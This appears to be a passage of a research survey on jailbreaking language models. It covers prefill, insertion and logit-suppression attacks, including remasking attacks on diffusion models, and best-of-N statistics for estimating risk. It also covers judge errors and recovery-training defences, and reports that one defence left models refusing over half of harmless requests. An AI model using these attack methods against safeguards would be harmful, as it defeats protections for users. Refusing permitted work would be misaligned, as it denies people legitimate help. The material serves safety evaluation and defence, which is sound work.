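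Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models*, changed only the prompt. They gave nine open reasoning models 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. All nine refused less often when the prompt presented the task as the model's own than when it presented the task as a user's request. The reasoning also grew from 9 steps to 17 on average, and the first step that raised a safety concern moved from step 3 to step 9, or from a third of the way through the reasoning to just over half.

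In another comparison, replacing short prompts with long ones that contained several tasks and redundant detail lowered the refusal rate from 21.5% to 4.0% for the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and from 29.2% to 0.6% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Both models were weakly protected even with short prompts.

These results don't show that the drift in reasoning caused the unsafe answers, because the prompt could have changed both. An injection experiment keeps the request fixed and changes only the reasoning. Peng and colleagues replaced the start of a model's reasoning and measured a fall in safe answers, which is better evidence that bad reasoning can lead to a bad answer.

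### Models that fill in tokens out of order

Diffusion language models can write the tokens of an answer out of order. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks. At each step, it predicts a token for every blank, fixes some of those predictions and leaves the other blanks for later. It normally doesn't revise a fixed token. A token near the start of the answer can therefore be fixed late in the process, or the reverse, which lets researchers study the effects of position and timing separately.

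In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) repeated Qi and colleagues' KL comparison on LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The aligned model differed from its base model mainly in the earliest generation steps, whether the models filled in the blanks from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. Safety training therefore mainly affects the tokens generated first, wherever they appear in the text.

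Diffusion language models are also vulnerable to forced text. Prefill attacks succeeded 64.0% to 69.6% of the time against LLaDA, its successor LLaDA-1.5, and Dream. Attacks that supplied harmful text with blanks to fill in succeeded 82.7% to 84.4% of the time.

In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fixed one compliant phrase in a 128-token answer before the first step and varied the phrase's position. The table shows the percentage of StrongREJECT requests that produced a harmful answer.

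| Position of the phrase | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Start | 93.9 | 74.1 |
| 12.5% of the way through | 71.9 | 31.6 |
| 25% | 51.1 | 20.5 |
| 50% | 38.3 | 5.1 |
| 75% | 29.7 | 5.1 |

The phrase's position clearly still matters, as it had little effect on Dream when placed in the second half of the answer. To test timing, Wang and colleagues made the models commit to a refusal word as soon as it became the top prediction at a chosen step. Doing this in the first few steps made the base models safer, but after about the eighth step it had little effect. They call this dependence on the earliest steps "shallow-step alignment".

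LLaDA often came close to refusing even when it complied. In 98% of its unsafe answers, a refusal word was the top prediction for one of the early positions at some step, but the model fixed such a word in place in only 4.1% of them. It fixed a refusal word in place in 98% of its safe answers.

*Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) found the opposite effect of position on LLaDA, where phrases in the middle of the answer did more harm than phrases at the start. However, the phrases at the start expressed agreement and those in the middle introduced a next step, so the wording changed along with the position. Wang and colleagues used the same phrase at every position, which makes their comparison more convincing, though the two studies also used different requests and judges.

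Xie and colleagues also found that LLaDA fills in its blanks roughly from left to right in practice. Prompts optimised to produce a chosen phrase succeeded 33% of the time at the first token and 2% at the thirtieth. An attacker who controls only the prompt therefore has little influence over the middle of the answer.

*Re-Mask and Redirect* (Singh, 2026) describes the closest equivalent to random insertion, in which the attacker interferes after a diffusion model has begun to refuse. On LLaDA, inserting a compliant phrase succeeded for 5.7% of requests, and erasing the start of the refusal without replacing it succeeded for 4.4%. Doing both succeeded for 76.1% of requests on LLaDA, 74.2% on LLaDA-1.5 and 81.8% on Dream.

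The refusal words left in place evidently protected LLaDA from the inserted phrase, whereas an earlier refusal had barely protected the left-to-right models. A likely reason is that a diffusion model fills a blank using the text on both sides, so refusal words after the inserted phrase still affect the result. Erasing them first makes the attack much more like an ordinary prefill.

Once harmful text is in place, further steps don't reliably remove it. In successful jailbreaks of LLaDA, *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that 80% of risky tokens remained after 32 steps and 72% after 96.

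Most of this evidence comes from two families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Singh argues that the risk extends to commercial services because Mercury 2, a diffusion model launched in February 2026, can show users its intermediate text. But to carry out these attacks, a user must be able to change that text, not just read it.

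## Statistical estimates of risk across many possible answers

A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so a test that samples one answer per request will usually miss harmful answers when they are rare. An attacker who can ask thousands of times will probably get one.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, compared greedy and sampled answers from five open-weight models. They gave each model the 313 StrongREJECT requests without any attack, and collected one greedy answer and 10,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1 for each request. An automatic judge scored every answer.

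| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer (%) | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The last four models look almost equally safe on the single-answer test but differ widely under repeated sampling. The ranking can also change, as when Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B on the single-answer test but to more after 1,000 samples.

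Even greedy decoding doesn't guarantee the same answer every time. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) explain that servers process many users' requests together, and the grouping affects how the hardware rounds its sums. If two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can decide which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

The rarer the failures, the more answers a tester needs to sample. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) concludes that about three answers per request reveal most of the vulnerability a tester could observe. The study compared one to five answers from very small models, some of which failed often. A failure that occurs in 1% of answers has only a 3% chance of appearing in a sample of three, so this conclusion doesn't carry over to models that fail rarely.

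### From one try to many

Let q be the probability that one answer to a particular request is harmful. One try avoids harm with probability 1 − q, and N independent tries all avoid it with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

With q = 1%, this is 1% for one try, 63% for 100 tries and more than 99.9% for 1,000.

Requests differ in how risky they are, so the success rate over a whole set is an average of this expression:

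ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − q)ᴺ],

where ASR@N is the attack success rate when each request gets N tries, and E is the average over requests. Putting the average q into the formula gives a different result. If every request has q = 1%, 100 tries succeed on 63% of requests. If half the requests have q = 0 and half have q = 2%, the average is still 1%, but 100 tries succeed on 87% of the risky half and none of the rest, or 43% overall. Extra risk adds little to a request that is already almost certain to fail, so a set of requests fails less often when the same total risk is concentrated in a few of them. The average q can therefore overstate success at N tries but never understate it.

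Estimating q separately for each request tends to cause the opposite error. A request with no harmful answers in 100 tries gets an estimate of zero. But a request with q = 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no harmful answer in 100 tries, and a 99% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

### Predicting success at large N

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid both errors by modelling how q varies between requests. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

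q^(α−1) (1 − q)^(β−1).

If q, the probability that a request produces a harmful answer on a single try, follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β across requests, then the number of harmful answers in n tries follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. The smaller α is, the more requests have a q close to zero. The tester chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. A request that never failed in the test then counts as probably, but not certainly, safe.

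Averaging (1 − q)ᴺ over the Beta distribution gives

1 − ASR@N = Γ(α+β) Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+N)] ≈ [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The share of requests that have not yet failed thus shrinks as a power of N. The version that usually worked best starts from the success rate measured at n tries, which removes the constant:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α.

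Suppose 60% of requests fail within 100 tries and α is 0.4. Going to 1,000 tries multiplies the remaining 40% by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4, so 16% are left and the predicted success rate is 84%. A larger α means that success rises faster with more tries. (One passage of the paper has this the wrong way round, contradicting its own formula.)

To validate the method, Feng and colleagues tested all 12 combinations of three prompt attacks, two models and two judges on 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then used a random 100 attempts to predict success at 1,000. The mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for separate estimates. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 errors in its results table average 1.66.) The largest error was 6.05 points. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, so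 the method tends to make models look safer than they are.

The same formula can estimate how many tries an attacker needs. In three examples, Feng and colleagues predicted that the model's safeguards would fail on 95% of requests within 466, 382 and 197 tries, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The ranking of attacks also depended on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request worked less often than a trained attack model on one try, but more often by the fifteenth.

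The method's accuracy depends on whether q follows a Beta distribution across real requests. Two of the 12 combinations failed a test of this and one was marginal, mainly because attacks succeeded almost always or almost never on unusually many requests. A Beta distribution implies that attacks on every request eventually succeed. That is wrong for the example above, in which half the requests have q = 0 and success can never exceed 50%. Feng and colleagues derive an extension that treats a share π of requests as unbreakable and multiplies the predicted success rate by 1 − π. But π is hard to estimate because 100 tries can't distinguish a q of zero from a very small one.

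The published confidence interval is also too narrow for some purposes because it includes uncertainty about α, but not about the success rate at n tries or the choice of a Beta distribution.

None of the three attacks interferes with generation. The method should suit an attacker who fixes one prefill and samples repeatedly after it, because those tries are independent and have the same chance of success, q. It is less suited to an attacker who works through a list of prefills, because each prefill has its own chance of success. Nobody has yet checked the method's accuracy in either case.

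### Estimating rare harmful answers

The method of Angell and colleagues estimates q for one request at a time. If the model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 500 ordinary samples have a 95% chance of containing none. They instead use importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then corrects for the substitution:

q ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ)/u(yᵢ).

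Here y₁ to yₖ are the sampled answers, h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is an answer's probability under the original model, and u is its probability under the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original model does, that answer is weighted by 1/1,000. Suppose 10% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each is 1,000 times as likely as under the original model. Then 500 samples contain about 50 harmful answers, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000.

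Angell and colleagues made the unsafe version by partly removing the refusal direction from the model's hidden states, which is also a way to attack the model. If the two versions differ too much, a few answers get very large weights and the estimate becomes erratic. To keep the versions similar, the method can mix their next-token probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first tokens. The researchers chose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

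Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 samples with direct counts from 10,000. Most estimates agreed closely with the counts, and they conclude that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They plot the error as an average log-ratio, which measures how many times too high or too low an estimate is. The comparison leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harm. According to the table above, that excludes more than 80% of requests for Olmo-3-7B and more than 70% for Phi-4. The comparison therefore doesn't cover the rarest harms, where the method would be most useful. For instance, an estimate of 5 in a trillion for one of Phi-4's requests has no independent confirmation.

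The unsafe version must be able to write every harmful answer that the original could. Mixing the two models guarantees this in principle, but a few hundred samples may miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version seldom writes. The estimate from that run will then be too low, even though the estimator is correct on average over many runs. The method also requires access to the weights.

A precise estimate for one wording of a request may be a poor guide to the risk from another. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harm. For one request, the estimated probability of harm from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst paraphrase.

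They then used the estimates to predict the worst case among new requests. If a share F of requests have a q below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. Predictions from 30% of the paraphrased requests matched the results on the other 70% well. However, they split the requests at random, so paraphrases of the same request probably ended up in both groups, which makes the test easier than predicting behaviour on new subjects.

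The estimator works for any input, so a tester could include a prefill in the input and estimate the probability of harm after it. Angell and colleagues did not test prefills.

### Searching for one harmful answer

Sampling may never reach an unlikely answer. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, therefore ask whether any sufficiently likely harmful answer exists. In their jailbreak oracle problem, the tester fixes a model, a prompt, a decoding scheme and a judge, and looks for an answer y such that

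P(y) ≥ τ(length of y), and the judge rates y as harmful.

The threshold τ has to be lower for longer answers because each extra token makes an exact sequence less probable. Lin and colleagues set τ to ε times the expected probability of an answer of the same length, usually with ε = 10⁻⁴.

This setting is described as covering harm that might appear once in 10,000 answers, but the threshold applies to one exact sequence of tokens. A million different harmful answers with a probability of 10⁻⁸ each add up to a 1% risk, yet a threshold of 10⁻⁷ excludes all of them. A long answer can also pass the threshold and still be so improbable that no user would ever see that exact text. The oracle therefore tests whether a certain kind of answer exists, and doesn't measure how often the model causes harm.

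With ten permitted tokens at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible answers of 20 tokens. The search program, Boa, begins with ten ordinary samples. If none is harmful, it explores the tree of possible answers, starting with the branches whose partial answers a judge scores as most promising. When it looks ahead from a branch, it chooses randomly among the permitted tokens for the first 20 positions, because safety training makes refusals the most likely openings. After that, it follows the model's probabilities.

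Lin and colleagues gave Boa ten minutes for each of 128 prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, it found a harmful answer for 24.2% of them, compared with 11.7% for ordinary sampling that processed the same number of tokens. Lowering ε to 10⁻⁸ raised Boa's rate to 31.3%.

If the judge is right, a harmful answer found this way proves that the model can produce it under those settings. A search that finds nothing proves much less. For Llama 3.1 8B, 69.5% of the searches ran out of time, and only about 6% finished without finding anything. Even a finished search covers only answers above the threshold under one decoding scheme, and it detects only those that one judge recognises as harmful.

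The decoding scheme made a large difference. With top-k sampling, Boa found harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B for more than 90% of the prompts, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. The model's default is top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9. If the token that begins a refusal has a probability of 95%, top-p sampling keeps only that token, so every compliant opening has a probability of zero. Top-k sampling always keeps the k most likely tokens, however improbable they are. Even if no harmful answer is possible under the default settings, one may become possible when a user changes them.

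### Errors by the judge

Sampling more answers per request gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, just as it gives the model more chances to produce a harmful answer. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a test with 10,000 answers per request will record at least one harmful answer for about 63% of requests, even if the model never produces any. The estimators also overstate the risk, because they count each false alarm as a successful attack and extrapolate from it.

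The simplest judge searches answers for refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a successful attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared this keyword check with a model judge that also scored how specific and convincing an answer was. Attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by the keyword check and 2.7% by the model judge. The researchers read 50 of the selected answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 had just translated the request back into English.

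They also asked Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without any attack. The keyword check found at least one success for every request, the trained classifier for 80% of requests and the model judge for 50%. A person who read the answers put the figure at about 42%, though without using a formal standard. No judge was the strictest in every test. For one attack based on fictional scenarios, the trained classifier found no successes, while the model judge found a success rate of 37.3%.

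The main deep-prefill and random-insertion experiments also relied on keyword checks, so their success rates may include answers that were neither refusals nor harmful.

Model judges also misclassify answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) measures precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful answers that a judge flags. A dedicated safety classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models used as judges had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. Adding a refusal sentence before an otherwise unchanged harmful answer reversed these judges' verdicts 39% to 88% of the time. A random-insertion test also produces answers in which harmful text follows a refusal, so a model judge that reads the whole answer could miss many successful attacks.

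*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit with more than 6,400 human labels, covering four models and five ways of obtaining harmful answers. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges did little better than chance. But people labelled only answers that another judge had flagged, which left out the easy refusals. The audit therefore measures how well judges sort flagged answers, but not how many harmful answers the first judge missed.

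That first judge was a trained version of StrongREJECT, which Angell and colleagues also used, with a stricter cut-off. People rejected a large share of the answers it had flagged, so some of the answers counted as harmful in the 10,000-sample results may be false alarms. The 17.9% figure for Olmo-3-7B limits how common false alarms can be on plain refusals, since a judge that often flagged refusals would have produced a higher figure. The judge could still make more errors on the stranger answers that other models give.

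The judge's precision also falls as harm becomes rarer. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers, only about 9% of the flagged answers are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the correction moved an attack based on heavy resampling from the highest success rate to the lowest. Collecting several flagged answers per request also helps, though less if the judge makes the same mistake about all of them.

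Using more judges doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the same audit, the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Struppek and colleagues required two judges to agree on their prefill results, which reduces errors that only one judge makes but not errors that both share.

A judge may also be one of the models under test, as GPT-4.1-mini was in three of the 12 combinations that Feng and colleagues studied. Their results show no sign that it judged its own answers more leniently. It reported less harm than a separate classifier did, by an average of about 3 percentage points on its own answers and 5 on Llama's. However, most of the harm rates were close to 100%, which leaves little room for a bias to appear. Nguyen and colleagues point to a related problem in their own study, where the judging model also helped write or select the prompts for two of the attacks.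 An attack developed this way may produce answers that the judge rates as harmful but that contain nothing harmful.

### Which text counts

Hiding the forced text from the judge prevents the attacker's words from being counted as the model's. But the continuation may then start mid-sentence or at the fourth step of a list, and the judge may not recognise it as harmful. The judge could instead read everything but score only the continuation. A tester can check this by giving the judge the same forced text followed by a refusal, since any harm it reports then comes from the forced text.

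Testers also need a rule for models that write harmful reasoning and then refuse. Angell and colleagues distinguish a judge that scores only the final answer from one that scores the whole output. The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than any difference between models. Suppose that out of 100 outputs, five end in a harmful answer and another 60 contain harmful reasoning before a refusal. The success rate is 5% if the judge scores only the final answer and 65% if it scores the whole output. Both figures are useful, because only some users can read the reasoning.

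### Models that notice inserted text

Tests that insert text into a model's output usually assume that the model treats the text as its own. Wang and colleagues call a model's ability to distinguish inserted text from its own prefill awareness. They studied it with everyday choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, because a model might reject harmful content for other reasons. They kept only questions on which the model's preference was stable across seven wordings, then inserted text arguing for one side into the reasoning, the start of the answer or an earlier turn.

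The researchers measured detection by asking the model afterwards whether someone else had written any of its text. They measured resistance by checking whether its final choice departed from the inserted text. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of insertions that opposed its preference, depending on where the text was inserted, and never flagged its own text. With the most helpful form of questioning, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

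Models often detected an insertion without resisting it, or resisted it without detecting it. When the insertion was at the start of the answer, Claude Opus 4.5 detected the inserted text but still followed it in 28% of cases, and resisted without detecting it in 12%. Unfamiliar style in the inserted text mainly affected detection, while disagreement with the model's usual preference mainly affected resistance. Models almost never mentioned an insertion unless asked.

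Some of the clues were unintended artifacts of the test. The evaluation software had added hidden formatting tags to messages written by GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited those tags as a reason to think it hadn't written the messages. Detection rates changed when the researchers removed the tags.

How much this distorts a test depends on what the test is for. If it simulates an attacker who writes a prefill, resistance that comes from noticing the prefill is real protection. That protection may still be weaker than it looks, because an attacker could imitate the model's style, and Wang and colleagues found that imitation reduced detection. The distortion is greater if the test uses a prefill to find out whether the model would recover after starting a harmful answer by itself, because the model may reject text it didn't write but continue its own. Most of the long harmful openings in the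 experiments described earlier came from other models, so those experiments can't rule this out.

Wang and colleagues recommend reporting detection and resistance separately and making prefills more realistic. A tester could also sample the model many times, keep its rare harmful openings and use those as prefills.

### What a robustness report needs

Forced text can vary in length and in where it appears, so a single success rate leaves out most of what a defender needs to know. Let i be the number of answer tokens before the harmful text, d the number of harmful tokens inserted, and qᵣ(i, d) the probability that the model then continues harmfully on request r. With R requests and N tries for each,

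A(i, d, N) = (1/R) Σᵣ [1 − (1 − qᵣ(i, d))ᴺ].

An ordinary prefill has position i = 0, and increasing the depth d gives a curve of success against depth. Increasing i with d fixed gives a curve of success against position. A report should include both curves, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

Testers should report the worst point on each curve as well as the average. Suppose a model continues harmfully 5% of the time at nine tested depths and 80% of the time at a tenth. The average is 12.5%, but an attacker who can choose the depth succeeds 80% of the time. As with the best-kind and any-kind rates for prefills, an attacker who can choose a different point for each request may do better still. Picking the highest of many measured rates favours points that were high by chance, so testers should find the worst point using some of the requests and measure its rate on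 the rest.

Researchers should also plot the success rate against N, the number of answers sampled per request, next to the same curve for answers generated without the attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this matched baseline and a statement of whether the rate counts answers or requests. The result also depends on the decoding settings, the length of the continuation and the text given to the judge. Researchers should estimate the judge's precision and recall from a sample of human-labelled answers, including some that the judge classified as harmless.

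Confidence intervals have to reflect the number of requests as well as the number of answers. If an attack succeeds on 25 of 50 requests, the 95% interval for similar requests runs from about 37% to 63%, and sampling each request 100 more times does little to narrow it. Answers to the same request also tend to succeed or fail together, so a bootstrap, which recalculates the rate on many random resamples of the data, should resample whole requests with all their answers. Even when no attack succeeds, the interval extends above zero. Zero successes in 100 independent tries on one request are compatible with a per-try success probability q of up to about 3%. If q were 3%, at least one of 100 further tries would succeed 95% of the time.

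## Trials of training that teaches recovery

Ordinary safety training gives a model almost no practice at stopping a harmful answer it has already started. Since 2024, several teams have tried to add that practice. Their methods work well against attacks that resemble the training examples, but an attacker who controls generation can choose a different attack.

### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues proposed the recovery example as a remedy for shallow alignment. It consists of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r, which interrupts the answer without any transition, sometimes in the middle of a step. Qi and colleagues mixed these examples with harmless requests x′, using the original model's own answers y′ as targets, and minimised the average of

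L = −α log p(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) − (1 − α) log p(y′ | x′).

The loss covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful opening. The length of that opening, k, was 0 half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. α was 0.2, so the harmless requests had four times the weight of the harmful ones.

Prefills of 5 to 40 harmful tokens succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat 42.1% to 57.0% of the time before this training and 2.8% to 4.5% of the time afterwards. The training also helped against attacks that were not in the examples, though less evenly. On HEx-PHI, the success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3% for attacks that vary the sampling settings, but only from 36.5% to 18.4% for GCG, which searches for a string to add to the request.

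The training slightly lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on general instructions, from 51.8% to 49.5%. This test is a poor measure of over-refusal, however, because few general instructions look dangerous.

Later tests were less favourable. In deep-prefill experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that even deeply aligned models failed to recover after long harmful openings. Other teams found vulnerabilities to insertions and logit suppression.

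### Training against the worst insertion

Lyu and colleagues extended recovery training to harmful text anywhere in an answer. Their adversarial safety alignment alternates between a search and a training step. The search, or inner step, looks for the partial answer τ* from which the current model is likeliest to continue harmfully. The outer step then trains the model to refuse from that point, by minimising

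−log p(r | x, τ*), where τ* has the highest margin Φ among the candidates.

The margin, described earlier, compares the probability of more harmful text with that of a new refusal. Searching every possible partial answer is impractical, so for each request Lyu and colleagues picked 32 random points in a refusal, inserted the same 50 harmful tokens at each, and trained on the resulting partial answer with the highest margin. Harmless requests made up half of the total loss.

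They compared this insertion training with training on ordinary refusals and with prefill training, in which every recovery example began with 50 harmful tokens. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Training | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random insertion | Ordinary refusals | 76.6 | 80.4 | 83.6 | 85.8 |
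| | Prefill | 18.4 | 22.3 | 27.6 | 34.3 |
| | Insertion | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Prefill | Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 84.3 |
| | Prefill | 3.8 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 20.9 |
| | Insertion | 6.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 21.2 |

Insertion training transferred to prefills better than prefill training transferred to insertions. On this model, the two methods did about equally well against prefills, with differences that were small compared with the variation between runs. On Gemma-2-9b-it, prefills of every length succeeded 5 to 7 percentage points more often after insertion training than after prefill training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, insertion training did as well as prefill training or better against all but the shortest prefills. So training at random points in a refusal doesn't fully replace training at the start of the answer.

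Long prefills also remained a problem. After either kind of recovery training, a 100-token prefill succeeded about one time in five, probably because the training examples had only 50 harmful tokens. Lyu and colleagues suggest varying that number, as Qi and colleagues had done.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search, because none of the three models was trained on random insertions without the search. Much of the gain might come from showing the model harmful text in more places. The keyword check on the next 50 tokens also favours recovery training somewhat, because that training teaches the model to write refusal phrases at that point. A model that refused briefly and then went back to the harmful answer would still pass the check.

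Insertion training also reduced GCG's success rate on 200 requests from 34.5% to 2.5%. That test compared the trained model only with the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, so it doesn't show whether training with insertions protects against GCG better than training with prefills.

### Matched and unmatched attacks

A low success rate against the attack used in training is weak evidence of general robustness. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, a model given prefill training resisted about 96% of attacks that used 25-token prefills but failed against 34.3% of those that used 100-token insertions, which an attacker could make with the same access.

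*INSEP* (2026), a defence mainly against the removal of a model's refusal direction, trains the model to refuse after openings drawn at random from a pool of 86. The pool includes formal and terse phrases, headings and numbered steps, and the test uses openings from outside it. Testing on new openings helps detect a model that has only memorised a few phrases. But an unfamiliar opening is still a prefill, so a tester also needs other kinds of attack.

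### A harmless answer in place of a refusal

An attacker who controls the logits can suppress a late refusal as well as an early one. To measure how much this weakens recovery training, Rachidy and colleagues forced a compliant opening and lowered the logits of refusal words throughout the answer. The attack succeeded on 92.6% of AdvBench requests against the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and on 59.4% against a copy trained on recovery examples with Qi and colleagues' published code and data.

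Their own defence, Strategic Deflection, trains the model to answer a related but harmless question. Asked how to steal from a museum, for example, the model describes how museums protect their collections. The training data pair this answer, y⁺, with a harmful one, y⁻, and both begin with the same phrase of agreement. The model therefore can't tell them apart by their openings and has to learn the difference from what follows. A hundred harmful requests and 34 such phrases gave 3,400 pairs. The loss for each pair is

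L = −log σ(β log p(y⁺ | x) − β log p(y⁻ | x)) − λ log p(y⁺ | x),

where the first term makes the harmless answer likelier than the harmful one and the second makes it likely in its own right.

The same attack's success rate fell to 34.9% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. It fell from 89.3% to 8.5% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 94.7% to 13.1% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The loss function made a large difference. When the Llama 3.2 model was trained on the same data with DPO, the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time. One likely reason is that DPO can satisfy its objective by making the harmful answer less likely, without making the harmless answer likely enough for the model to write it under attack.

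The attack's forced opening closely resembles one of the training phrases, so the test partly matched the training. Rachidy and colleagues tested only this attack and plain requests. An attacker who knew about the defence could supply a longer, more specific opening that makes it harder for the model to change the subject.

Accuracy changed little on four short tests of general ability, and the knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics scores fell by at most two percentage points. None of the four tests concentrates on harmless questions that look dangerous. Deflection could do the most damage on those questions, because the model might answer a different question without telling the user that it had declined the original one.

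### Recovery in reasoning models

A reasoning model needs to recover from bad reasoning as well as from a bad opening to its answer. For half of their training requests, Peng and colleagues replaced the start of the model's reasoning with up to 500 words from another model. The inserted reasoning was unsafe when the request was harmful and overcautious when it was harmless. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reaching the right answer despite the insertion. The overcautious insertions matter because a model trained only on unsafe ones could do well by refusing everything.

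Their reward depends only on the final answer, so a model could earn it by reasoning harmfully and then refusing. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same kind of training but also rewards safe reasoning. However, its training and tests generate misleading reasoning by the same procedure, so they are matched tests.

Other methods train the model to assess a request before it answers. Safety training of this kind can damage reasoning ability, a loss that Sun and colleagues call the safety tax. They define it as the fall in performance on harmless reasoning tasks, or zero if performance improves. Their method for avoiding it compares the gradient g_s of the safety objective with the gradient g_r of the reasoning objective. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part:

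g̃_s = g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−1, 2), the corrected safety gradient is (0, 2), which no longer conflicts with the reasoning objective. The guarantee is approximate because it holds only for very small training steps and for the reasoning tasks sampled at that step. Still, Sun and colleagues report better safety and less over-refusal than earlier methods, without a loss of general reasoning.

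Ma and colleagues, whose models commit to a decision before replying, found a much larger increase in over-refusal. After training with a simple rule that rewarded the correct decision, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average safety score in conversations that led up to a harmful request rose from 59.9% to 90.4%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 46.1% to 93.4%. Performance on six general tests hardly changed. But on XSB, a test of over-refusal, Llama refused 54.4% of harmless requests, up from 30.0%, and Qwen refused 56.8%, up from 15.6%.

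A model that refuses more than half of the harmless requests in such a test would frustrate many people who work on sensitive subjects, though Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest. Almost none of this loss showed up in the general tests, so steady scores in mathematics or general knowledge are poor evidence that a defence leaves ordinary users unaffected.

### Discarding a bad start

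A model can also learn to mark its own text for deletion. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to produce a special reset token after an unsafe opening and then start again. The software that serves the model removes everything before the token, so the user sees only the new answer.

After supervised training on examples of an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer, Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of the safety test requests. Adding DPO pairs that favoured resetting after an unsafe opening and disfavoured it after a safe one raised the rate to 49.9%. Most of these resets were probably unnecessary, since the same model trained without backtracking gave unsafe answers to only 5.2% of the requests. On this test, resets delayed the first visible word by about a second on average and reduced throughput by about 12%. On ordinary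 requests, the models almost never reset.

Unsafe answers from Llama fell to 1.5%, with no loss on a test of general helpfulness. The attack results below are percentages of requests.

| Attack | Gemma-2-2B, no backtracking | Gemma-2-2B, backtracking | Llama-3-8B, no backtracking | Llama-3-8B, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 50.4 | 11.6 | 85.0 | 2.6 |
| GCG | 77.0 | 32.0 | 62.5 | 16.5 |
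| GCG adapted to prevent resets | 82.0 | 27.5 | 73.0 | 21.0 |
| AutoDAN | 82.0 | 60.0 | 84.0 | 37.0 |

The adapted attack targeted the defence by searching for a string that would both elicit a harmful answer and keep the reset token's probability below about 0.7% at every position. Whenever the model reset anyway, the attack extended its target text and searched again, for up to an hour of computing per request. Yet AutoDAN, which rewrites hand-made jailbreak prompts and wasn't designed to prevent resets, did better against both models. An adapted attack can fail because its search is poor, so its success rate isn't an upper limit on what an informed attacker could achieve.

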